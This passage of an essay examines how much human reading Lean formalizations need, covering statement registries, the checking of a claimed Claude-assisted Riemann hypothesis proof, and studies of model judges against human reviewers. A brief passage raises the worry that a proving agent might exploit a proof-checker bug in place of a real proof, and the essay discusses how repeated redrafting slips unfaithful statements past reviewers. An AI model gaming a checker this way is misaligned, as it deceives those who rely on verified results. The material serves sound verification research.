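Whether a formal statement passes review depends on the standard applied, as the stricter recheck in *Fyan* showed. No theorem determines which of its two rules was right, so somebody had to choose. A second program could check that choice, but it would need a standard too. The checking has to stop somewhere, and on this argument it stops with a person.

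A human probably does have to judge what was meant, but may not have much to read. People trust thousands of Lean proofs because they trust one small kernel, and one page of rules for judging statements can similarly cover thousands of them. But unlike the kernel, which applies its rules the same way every time, a model can misapply even a perfect page of rules. So a person has to approve the rules, and someone also has to check the model's verdicts on statements whose correct verdicts are known. Those known verdicts ultimately come from people.

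The amount of reading this takes doesn't grow with the number of statements the model will go on to review. Suppose a project wants to be 95% confident that its machine reviewer misses fewer than 1% of unfaithful statements. It is enough for the reviewer to catch all of 300 randomly chosen unfaithful ones, because a reviewer with a 1% miss rate would do so with a probability of only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If one statement in five is unfaithful, people have to label about 1,500 statements to find 300 unfaithful ones. At five minutes each, that takes 125 hours, compared with 94,000 hours to read the largest collection once. The sample has to resemble the statements the reviewer will check later, so a project that moves into a new branch of mathematics or switches to another translator has to take a new one.

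De Millo and colleagues raised another difficulty that makes sampling even harder. They argued that showing a program meets its specification is worth something only if the two were derived independently. In practice, people revise each in light of the other. Formalization systems now do something similar when they redraft a rejected statement until a reviewer approves it.

Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of unfaithful statements, and a translator that has misunderstood the source submits ten different unfaithful drafts. If the reviewer's mistakes on separate drafts are independent, the chance that at least one draft gets through is $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. A human reviewer with the same miss rate would do no better. A miss rate measured on first drafts is therefore a poor guide to the final statements, so a project should sample those instead.

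Because of the regress, people have a continuing job. They choose the standard, and they judge enough statements themselves to find out whether the machines are following it.

### The authority of the person who asked

In a lab discussion about whether AI coding assistants improve research, a colleague of Brando Miranda worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim, trust the output and move on. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) answers that in mathematics nobody has to read everything. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and beyond most people's ability to audit, but the theorem is short. If both are written in Lean, a person has to check only the theorem.

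Miranda acknowledges that the remaining work isn't easy. The person has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and somebody who skims those is no better off than before. He calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In an addendum about that report, Miranda says that informal expert review will not scale by itself as such arguments become more superhuman. He thinks Lean reduces the reviewer's job to the part that still needs a person.

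This division of labor addresses much of what worried De Millo and colleagues in 1979. They thought verification was hopeless because nobody would read the verifications, and they doubted that a program could ever do the work unsupervised. According to Barwise, Fetzer replied that the social process among mathematicians only identifies which informal proofs are sketches of real formal ones. Lean now largely does this. Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, and in his comment on that letter he says the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions.

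One of those observations, that real specifications tend to be long and peculiar, still counts against Miranda's argument. De Millo and colleagues mention that the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Miranda's example, Fermat's Last Theorem, is about as favorable to his argument as any he could have picked.

Miranda says a person must do the remaining part because it depends on intent, and he suspects that knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one". He says he doesn't know whether machines could eventually learn to ask the right question.

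The person who asked has a special authority over what was meant, but it covers less than it seems to. The newcomer who wrote out Goldbach's conjecture on the Lean forum knew the conjecture but couldn't tell whether the Lean code expressed it. Voss could tell, despite having no special authority over what the newcomer meant. Reading Lean is a skill, and a model may have it. Only the asker can say which of several things they wanted, but they can often do that without reading any Lean. For example, someone who wants a sorting program can say whether 2, 2, 3 counts as sorted.

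Many formal statements can be checked without asking the person who posed the problem what they meant. The meaning of Goldbach's conjecture is public, so anyone competent can judge whether a Lean version gets it right. The same is true of most textbook exercises, except those whose wording is ambiguous or mistaken. The poser's authority matters when the intention is private or new, such as a definition someone is inventing, the interface of a piece of software, or a conjecture nobody has stated before.

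In such cases the intention may be incomplete. Someone who has never thought about repeated entries has no intention about them until the example makes them decide. Smith says something similar about validity, where the initial ideas are too loose for a later definition to count as what people meant all along. De Millo and colleagues give a larger example, Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the corners, edges and faces of solids, which mathematicians kept reformulating for almost two hundred years. No reviewer, human or machine, can detect a meaning that nobody has settled. A model can find the case that forces a decision, but the person whose question it is must make it.

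This argument is the best reason for keeping people involved. It shows that a person must set the goal and must settle whatever turns out to be unfinished in it. It gives no reason for a person to read each new statement about a concept everyone already agrees on.

### Someone to answer for the claim

People also want a person behind a claim, someone they can question and who will withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong, because that makes errors easier to correct. De Millo and colleagues don't make this argument, but their history of mathematics suggests why it matters. Kempe published a proof of the four-color conjecture in 1879, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In 1945 *Time* magazine wrongly announced that Rademacher had solved the Riemann hypothesis. They conclude that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct such errors.

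A person can be responsible for something without having inspected all of it. The director of a laboratory is responsible for measurements that other people took, and an engineer who signs off a bridge is responsible for calculations that software did. Both are expected to know why the procedure they relied on deserves trust and how it fails, and to act when it does. Someone who publishes 10,000 machine-checked statements could be responsible for them in the same way if they chose the standard and labeled the sample. Signing a statement doesn't make it faithful, but it is useful because of the incentive it gives the person signing.

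That incentive matters more when a machine has verified the result. De Millo and colleagues feared that people who believe a system is provably right will remove the safeguards they built in when they were less sure, making any failure massive. They called this the Titanic effect. A person whose name is on the claim has a reason to keep the safeguards. They also have a reason to read the statement of the headline theorem themselves, since it may be only a few lines long and people will remember their name if it is wrong.

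## The case for cutting down what a human has to read

Several projects now apply Miranda's point that a person has to check only the theorem, however long its proof is. A human reviews the claimed statement and its definitions, and the kernel checks the proof. The projects aim to cut the reading enough that the few people who can do it have time for it.

Under this plan, the amount of reading doesn't grow with the length of the proof. A machine-written proof may contain thousands of lemmas, some of which don't mean what their names suggest, but the kernel lets the proof rely only on what each lemma states. A misleading name therefore can't affect the main theorem. Reviewers still have to check the definitions in the theorem's statement, because an unfaithful one would change what the theorem means.

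A finished proof also rules out some of the mistakes a reviewer would otherwise have to look for. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. The example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it, so a reviewer who already has a proof needn't check for errors of this sort. The reviewer still has to look for errors that make a claim easier to prove than it should be, such as a misplaced "exists", contradictory hypotheses or an empty definition.

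All this assumes that the statement the person reads is the one the machine proved. Buzzard suggests four questions to ask of any result that someone has "checked in Lean":

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean itself?

Programs can answer the last three questions, given enough computing power. The projects below automate those and try to make the first quick for a person to answer.

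### Palomar's two files

In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new announcing the registry of that name, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that checking whether a Lean repository proves what it claims is "somewhat non-trivial", especially for people who aren't experts in Lean. Kim Morrison launched the registry in August 2026, according to the timeline on the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The Lean FRO incubated the registry with the research institute ICARM.

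Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model submission that authors can copy, shows how the registry separates what a person reads from what a machine checks. The main parts are:

- `Challenge.lean`, which contains the claimed statement with `sorry` where the proof would go, and any definitions of its own that the statement needs;
- `Solution.lean`, which contains the same statement with its proof, and can draw on a development of any length;
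- a metadata file with a plain description of the result, its sources, its authors, how much of the work AI did, and what review it has had.

Comparator then checks that the statement in the Solution matches the one in the Challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It also runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, on Palomar, through two independently written kernels. It does all this in a sandbox, because a submission is a program and could contain malicious code.

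Suppose someone submits the Goldbach proof with the misplaced arrow. If the Challenge file has the correct "and", Comparator rejects the submission. If the Challenge file has the arrow too, the submission passes, but the reader can look for the error in a file of a few lines instead of a repository.

The Challenge would be useless if its definitions could come from anywhere. In *MENTA v6*, posted on the Lean forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced a complete formalization, without `sorry`, of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, Rothgang replied by quoting a line of the code labelled in a comment as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A reader who saw only the final theorem could easily have missed this.

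Palomar requires everything the Challenge imports, directly or indirectly, to come from Lean's core, Mathlib, the computer science library CSLib or Tau Ceti. A home-made placeholder for the zeta function would therefore have to be in the Challenge itself, where a reviewer can see it. The import rule doesn't apply to libraries that only the proof uses. The Challenge also can't exceed 1,000 lines or 100 KiB, and each definition in it needs a comment explaining it.

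Tau Ceti is the weak point in this arrangement. AI agents write it, so its definitions are less trusted than Mathlib's, and Palomar flags any Challenge that imports it. But the 1,000-line limit on the Challenge doesn't count the imported library, so a claim that needs many new definitions can have a very short Challenge and still take a long time to review.

Palomar also has a language model compare each formal statement with its informal description, and its policy, as mentioned earlier, tells readers that this is not expert review. The template is equally careful about what the mechanical checks achieve. A passed check establishes that Lean accepts the project and that the recorded solution proves the recorded statement from the permitted axioms. By the template's own list, it does not establish:

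- mathematical significance;
- fidelity to a source;
- novelty;
- peer review.

Palomar shortens statement review, but it does not check whether a statement is faithful to its source, which is the property in dispute. Nor does it ensure that anyone else checks. The metadata file has a field for review status, but the submitter fills it in. The size limit reduces the reading for each entry, but the total still grows with the number of entries. A thousand entries at the limit would come to a million lines of Challenge files.

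### Getting somebody to do the reading

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system that assigns reading to a specified kind of person and keeps a record of that reading. EconCSLib is a Lean library for research in economics and computation, on topics such as auctions, voting and matching markets. Language models write its code. In July 2026 the library had 986,391 lines and covered 20 papers in full and four in part.

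The Lean proofs for one paper can exceed a hundred thousand lines, but each paper has a file called `PaperInterface.lean` that holds only the paper's own definitions and theorem statements. A review dashboard shows each of the paper's statements beside its Lean version, and a person marks whether the translation is right. The system saves these verdicts so later readers can see which statements someone has checked. A language model also judges whether every statement in the paper has a Lean counterpart and whether each translation is accurate, and then audits the paper as a whole.

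Garg wrote 14 of the 20 fully formalized papers himself. For those, the reviewer at the dashboard can be the author, who has authority over what the theorems meant, and that is about as good as statement review gets. But Garg wants the system to serve researchers who don't know Lean, and he acknowledges that checking the translations is "ultimately limited" by the supply of contributors with enough Lean expertise. An economist at the dashboard may be like the newcomer on the Lean forum who knew Goldbach's conjecture but couldn't judge the Lean version.

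The interface file can also depend on definitions in the shared library, where no human validates them. Garg's agents move definitions there when they expect other papers to need them. If a theorem about an auction uses the library's definition of a truthful bidding rule, a reader of the interface file sees only the name and has to open the library to find out what it means. In a separate project by Bei and colleagues, also called EconCSLib, human experts write the main definitions and statements, and a model helps with the proofs. Garg describes the two projects as opposite ends of a tradeoff between speed and human curation, and hopes to use the curated definitions in his own library.

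VibeRegistry is a smaller attempt to have people vouch for formal statements. Its creator, gasstationmanager, notes in *Updates* that many researchers who use AI to write Lean are new to the language and may not know how a proof that compiles can mislead. The registry lists projects hosted elsewhere. For each project, a separate folder holds the theorem statements, and the programs Comparator and SafeVerify check the proofs against them. Human experts can then sign off on the statements.

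Because the expert signs the statements and not the proofs, authors should be able to replace a proof without asking for a new signature. The sign-off also gives later readers someone to question. But the registry had only a few entries when gasstationmanager described it, and it still needs experts to sign. The projects also don't share a set of definitions, which gasstationmanager concedes could get messy. An expert may have to learn two versions of the same concept before signing off on two projects.

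### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs where it equals zero carry information about how the prime numbers are spread out. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof.

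On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published no human-readable proof because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He published the Lean code instead. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading the code at one line per second would take about 4,800 hours.

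Mathematicians also could not simply ask the author to explain. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and wrote that his account of them "might make zero sense". He said the Lean code should settle any doubt. De Millo and colleagues described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining and reworking its proof, and that process had barely started.

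The statement, by contrast, was one line long, and Mathlib already contained it. It covers every complex number s and has three hypotheses and a conclusion:

- `riemannZeta s = 0`, meaning that zeta is zero at s;
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, where `¬` means "not", so that s is not one of the numbers −2(n + 1);
- `s ≠ 1`, meaning that s is not 1;
- the conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning that the real part of s is 1/2.

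A reviewer can check for the usual traps in a few minutes. Since n can be 0, −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the zeros Riemann set aside. The fraction 1/2 is a real number because `s.re` is. In the natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0, which would change the claim. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib has to assign one, and that choice shouldn't affect the hypothesis. The assumptions don't contradict each other, since many known zeros satisfy them all, the first at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

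The remaining name is `riemannZeta`. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how the zeta function and related functions were added to Mathlib, along with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They also used the same machinery to prove Dirichlet's theorem that an arithmetic progression contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. A seriously wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have hindered that proof. Their account appeared in a journal in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's note.

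### How people checked it in a day

*Hindustan Times* expected the checking to take weeks, but the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day. The joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, expresses "full confidence" in the proof and addresses Buzzard's four questions in turn.

For the first question, whether the statement is right, the communities relied on the earlier review of Mathlib's definition by experts in Lean and number theory. For the second, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. For the third, volunteers wrote a file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and a comparison tool in the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. For the fourth, several proof checkers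 written in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept the most detailed public record of the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists each check with its result, log and the files needed to repeat it. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, all 175,187 files had compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda had accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

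Sutherland's table records that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. A reader wouldn't think to ask for this comparison, but statement review depends on it, because a proof could otherwise come with an altered copy of Mathlib in which `RiemannHypothesis` was defined as something easier to prove. Even the isolated statements, together with everything they refer to, came to 51,692 declarations, nearly all from Mathlib and Lean's core. Nobody reread those, and the one-line review was possible because other people had reviewed them over several years.

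Sutherland also tested the definition by using the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, HeadTopics reports. If Mathlib's definition had been weaker than the real hypothesis, those derivations should have failed. This is the weaker version of Kreisel's method, in which Lean proves that a definition has the properties it should.

The checker lean4lean hit its default step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron could not process one construction in the proof and stopped without a verdict. Sutherland was still running the full export through Lean's own kernel on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. The joint statement had already listed Lean's kernel among those that accepted the export, presumably based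 on someone else's run.

A more basic worry about leaving 17 million lines unread is that a bug in the kernel could let a false step through. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to wonder whether a proving agent might use one instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unprompted. In response to the worry, he wrote the proof checker con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. It accepted Alpöge's proof in just over three minutes.

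Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped check a result it had helped prove. The checking was not circular, because the verdicts came from the kernels and the comparison tools, not from a model's opinion of the proof. People elsewhere also repeated the main steps.

### How far the generalized claim goes

Alpöge's note also claimed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Its English is less definite than the Lean here, because mathematicians use that name for several claims. The narrowest concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function except that a repeating pattern of weights, called a character, multiplies the terms of the series. Wider versions cover other families, including the L-functions of elliptic curves.

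Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the announcement covers Dirichlet L-functions. The Hindustan Times describes the generalized hypothesis only as "a broader version of the problem". A later repository by other Anthropic staff, lsernau's *grh-lean*, is described without qualification as "A short Lean 4 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". Sutherland warns on his page that "GRH" there means Dirichlet L-functions only. The checks cover every character and every modulus, meaning every possible length of the repeating pattern.

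The level of assurance also differs between the claims:

| Claim | Where the formal statement comes from | Who says it matches the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A definition already in Mathlib | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland; Rubinstein |
| Generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | One of the further theorems in the released proof | Sutherland; Rubinstein |
| Generalized hypothesis for wider families | No formal statement in the released proof | Nobody |

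The joint statement doesn't mention the generalized hypothesis, so its "full confidence" applies only to the Riemann hypothesis. There is no particular reason to doubt the Dirichlet version, which passed the same mechanical checks and whose ingredients Loeffler and Stoll had also put into Mathlib. But its statement needed a fresh reading. Rubinstein provided one by publishing the five main theorems in Lean and explaining why they express the intended claims. Someone who read only the headlines and took "generalized" to include elliptic curves would believe a claim that nobody had checked. Reading the formal statement would prevent that mistake, and in this case it doesn't take long.

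### A shorter proof of the same statements

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a rewritten proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original, and an edition for readers has about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, says the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new one in an hour or two. Volunteers had earlier tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the main theorems never used, but found that this would remove only about 8% of it.

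The rewrite required almost no new statement review, because the five theorem statements hadn't changed. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition, and on 26 November, after five hours, it confirmed that the new proof established exactly the statements in the challenge file. All six kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computing cluster doesn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result. The proof had changed completely within a week, yet nobody had to reconsider what the Riemann hypothesis means. This is the strongest practical evidence for the third position.

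A short statement lets people know that a theorem is true long before they understand why. ITHome reports that no mathematician had read even the short version through, and that no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

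### Why this is the most favorable case

Mathlib's contributors had no proof to protect when they wrote the definition, and they finished it well before Alpöge and Claude began. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could therefore have shaped it to fit something they knew how to prove. De Millo and colleagues asked for this kind of independence between specification and program, but it is unusual. When a new theorem by an AI system is announced, the same system has often written the statement, the definitions and the proof.

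It also helps that the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis is as public as that of Goldbach's conjecture, and that Sutherland could test the definition against equivalent forms found over more than a century of work. A conjecture from last month would not have those equivalent forms to test against.

Because the Riemann proof was famous, it also attracted readers and people with the hardware to check it. Repeating the Comparator run on the original proof takes roughly 100 GB of memory, and dozens of people with access to large machines were eager to spend a weekend on it. Even Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile another Anthropic proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company had to lend him a bigger machine. An ordinary registry entry is likely to get automatic checks but not dozens of volunteers. The classification of finite simple groups is also among the most famous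 theorems in mathematics, but before the Riemann proof appeared, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups behind a machine-written proof of it.

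## Whether machine reviewers are more accurate than human ones

People who favor automated review argue that human reviewers miss errors too, while those who would rather reduce how much humans must read assume that humans will judge the remaining statements correctly. A fair test of both views would give humans and models the same statements and independently establish which ones are unfaithful. Most existing studies use an easier design in which one kind of reviewer checks the other's judgments, so they can reveal only the mistakes of whichever went first.

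### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

The clearest evidence that careful experts miss errors comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Buzzard and is mostly based at Imperial College London, went through the 207 papers that the *Annals*, a leading journal of pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026. Over ten months they wrote the main theorems of 50 of them in Lean by hand, without proofs. They used Mathlib's definitions where they could, and usually added missing definitions of general interest to it.

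Mathematicians on the team then reviewed each statement in depth. They looked for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, their own misreadings and inconsistencies with the paper. A few times the paper itself seemed to lack a hypothesis, so they asked its authors what they had meant.

Next, the team ran three AI audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again, all at very high effort settings. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in each theorem statement and the definitions it relied on. They also encouraged the models to test special cases and look for an easy proof or disproof, since either would suggest a misformalization. People reviewed whatever the models reported.

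For 32 of the 50 papers, the models found nothing of mathematical significance. For 11, they found mistakes in the Lean statement. For the remaining 7, they found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. One of these theorems gives an upper bound on a probability, and the bound contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, because the probability is positive. The theorem lacked the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

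AI found errors in 22% of the statements after specialists had written and reviewed them, and it may have missed others. Browning and colleagues report that nobody has found another misformalization since the release. By 2 October 2026, about six weeks after the statements went onto a public leaderboard, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but some may still be too weak.

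The 22% is not a miss rate either, because Browning and colleagues report only the errors left when the AI audit began, not how many the human reviewers had already caught. The reviewers left 11 errors, so they would have missed 25% if they had caught 33, and 73% if they had caught 4. The AI's false alarm rate is also unknown, because Browning and colleagues don't count the reports that people dismissed.

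The models caught all 11 errors and the human reviewers caught none, but this doesn't show that the models are more accurate, because the count included only errors that the humans had missed and the models had found. The models also had two advantages that a person could have. They were reading the statements fresh, whereas the human reviewers came mostly from the team that had written them, so an outside expert might have caught some of the same errors. The models could also run tests in Lean.

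I think the result makes a strong case for running a good model over statements that people have already reviewed.

It makes a weaker case for dropping the human review, because models working alone would also have to catch the errors that people had already removed. The sample leans toward theorems that are easy to state, with 36 of the 40 papers the team rated easiest to put into Lean and none of the 74 it rated hardest.

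### People checking the models' verdicts

In *Beyond Compilation*, models did the first review and people then checked it. The June 2026 version used 400 entries from open textbooks and lecture notes in real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated each entry into Lean, and it could search Mathlib and retry when Lean reported an error. Two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded each translation from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both grades were at least 9. Of the translations, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% passed. A later version cut the benchmark to 227 statements, and the gap was similar, with 87.2% compiling and 57.7% passing.

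Those pass rates are the models' opinion, so the team had people reread some of the translations. The four reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two of them are among the paper's authors. They used the same scale as the models. Where three people read a statement, the majority decided. The later version reports these audits, which also cover translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic:

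| Translations that people reread | Reviewers | Number | Judged faithful by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent, passed by the model judges | 1 | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 agent, compiled but rejected | 3 | 67 | 13 |
| Aristotle, passed by the model judges | 3 | 46 | 44 |
| Aristotle, compiled but rejected | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The two rows of rejected translations add up to the 74 mentioned earlier, of which 16 were faithful. In the June version, which has a larger benchmark, 24 of 136 were faithful.

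If the human verdicts are right, the table gives a rough estimate of the model judges' accuracy. They passed 131 of the agent's translations. If 3 in 70 of those were unfaithful, as in the sample, the judges let through about 6 unfaithful translations and stopped 54, a miss rate of about 9%. They wrongly rejected 13 and rightly passed about 125, a false alarm rate of about 9% as well. The miss rate is uncertain because it depends on three translations that a single reviewer rejected, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 4% to 22%. The Aristotle translations were a random sample, but only six of those that compiled were unfaithful by majority verdict, and the judges had passed two of the six.

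One false alarm concerned an exercise to prove that every contractible space, meaning one that can shrink continuously to a point, is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. All four people who scored the Lean version gave it 9 or 10. GPT-5.2 gave it 9, but Gemini gave it 5, so the Lean version failed.

Repeated grading by one judge would have removed many of these false alarms. When GPT-5.2 alone graded each of the 74 rejected translations three times, it accepted, by majority vote, 8 of the 16 faithful ones and only 1 of the 58 unfaithful ones. When the team also gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions that each translation used, it accepted the same 8 faithful translations.

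### How reliable the human verdicts are

All these rates treat the human majority as correct, but the reviewers often disagreed. Of the 67 rejected translations by the GPT-5.2 agent, one reviewer judged 22 faithful and another judged 18 faithful. The third scored only 62 and judged 8 faithful. On a similar set of 69 rejected translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27. A model judge had rejected all of these translations, so they were hard cases, and the reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary statements. Two of the three reviewers also said they had used a language model a little when judging.

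One disagreement was about a textbook exercise on matrix groups, which asks for a proof that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

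Checks in Lean have since shown that the human majority accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One required a group to have the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under *multiplication*, which is impossible because zero has no multiplicative inverse. Another used Mathlib's `HasSum` for an infinite series. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, which the textbook hadn't assumed. Both model judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted this translation.

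The team also built a stronger machine reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 agents with access to Lean reviewed each rejected translation, GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed it again after seeing the first review, and GPT-6.1 Sol settled any disagreement. This process caught 47 of the 57 translations that the human majority called unfaithful, a miss rate of about 18%. The Opus agents had flagged seven of the ten missed translations, but GPT-6.1 Sol overruled them in the final round.

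The process also flagged four translations that the majority had accepted, so all four counted as false alarms under the human labels. Lean confirmed that two of the translations were wrong, including the one about multiplication modulo 2p. The other two were at least debatable. One replaced Riemann integrability with Lebesgue integrability, and the other allowed an extra case that wasn't in the source. Scoring a model against human labels therefore counts it as wrong when it catches an error that people missed.

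### An old judge and a new translator

A judge's verdicts can also become less useful as translators improve. In October 2026 the team had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the 227 statements in a single attempt, with GPT-5.2 as the grader. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had compiled, but when the team put those through a similar two-model review, only 4 turned out to be translation errors.

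If a judge catches every error but also rejects 8% of faithful statements, its flags become less reliable as the translator improves. If a translator gets 300 of 1,000 statements wrong, the judge flags those 300 and 56 faithful ones, so 84% of its flags are correct. If a better translator gets only 10 wrong, the judge flags those 10 and 79 faithful ones, so only 11% are correct. People who read the flagged statements would then spend most of their time on faithful ones and might stop taking the flags seriously.

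Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, which is a reason for caution, but Lean independently supports part of the result. In ten cases GPT-5.2 had passed one new model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other new model, and Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of them. One of those pairs was identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 had graded one copy 10 and the other 2. As noted earlier, any two proved theorems are equivalent, but that objection is weaker here because these proofs matched the hypotheses and conclusions directly.

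In another case, GPT-5.2 rejected a translation on the grounds that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended permutation. Computing the product in Lean gave the intended permutation.

### Two audits of M2F's library

Two audits of the library that M2F produced seem to contradict each other. In the human audit that *M2F* reports, experts compared 875 theorems with the passages they came from in a real analysis textbook, a convex analysis textbook and some material from research papers. They checked the quantifiers, the side conditions and the strength of the conclusion, and looked for assumptions that appeared only in the Lean version. All 875 theorems passed, and the audit led to no edits.

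In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) later used a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge the library that M2F had released. The model compared each Lean statement with an English one and decided whether each implied the other. An item usually counted as divergent if the Lean didn't imply the English. The model marked 463 of 1,864 items (25%) as divergent.

The two audits covered different sets of statements. M2F's experts read 875 theorems, so their audit left out at least 989 of the 1,864 items, possibly including all 463 divergent ones. Neither paper reports how many items the two sets share.

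The audits also used different reference texts. M2F's experts read the source books and papers. Meek and colleagues' judge read the comment M2F had written above the Lean code for 1,834 of the 1,864 items, and compared only the other 30 with a textbook. M2F instructs its models to keep these comments short and not to copy the source at length. A faithful theorem can therefore fail because its comment left out a condition, and an unfaithful one can pass because its comment repeats the same misreading. Meek and colleagues call the comparison with comments largely a self-consistency check. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how much of M2F's library is unfaithful to its sources.

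The acceptance rate also depends on which model is the judge. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two models compared the same 9,022 Lean candidates with their informal sources, and one accepted 30.0% of them while the other accepted 22.7%.

The clearest errors that Meek and colleagues describe come from their own project, a machine formalization of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. One theorem in the book covers matrices of any size n, but the Lean version consists of seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7. Other statements add hypotheses that aren't in the book, or cover only one part of a definition that has several.

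To check the judge, two authors who know Lean regraded 20 of its verdicts, also from that project, and their grades are the reference standard for this part of the study. They agreed with all 10 passes and with 8 of the 10 divergent verdicts. In both disagreements, the judge had misinterpreted a Mathlib convention. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if *some* constant bounds all its powers, and the Lean definition takes the constant as an input. Mathlib users do this routinely and add "there exists" when they use the definition, but the judge treated the constant as an extra hypothesis. If 8 in 10 divergent verdicts were correct across the whole project, about a third of its statements would be divergent instead of the 42% that the judge reported, but ten verdicts are too few to be confident of that.

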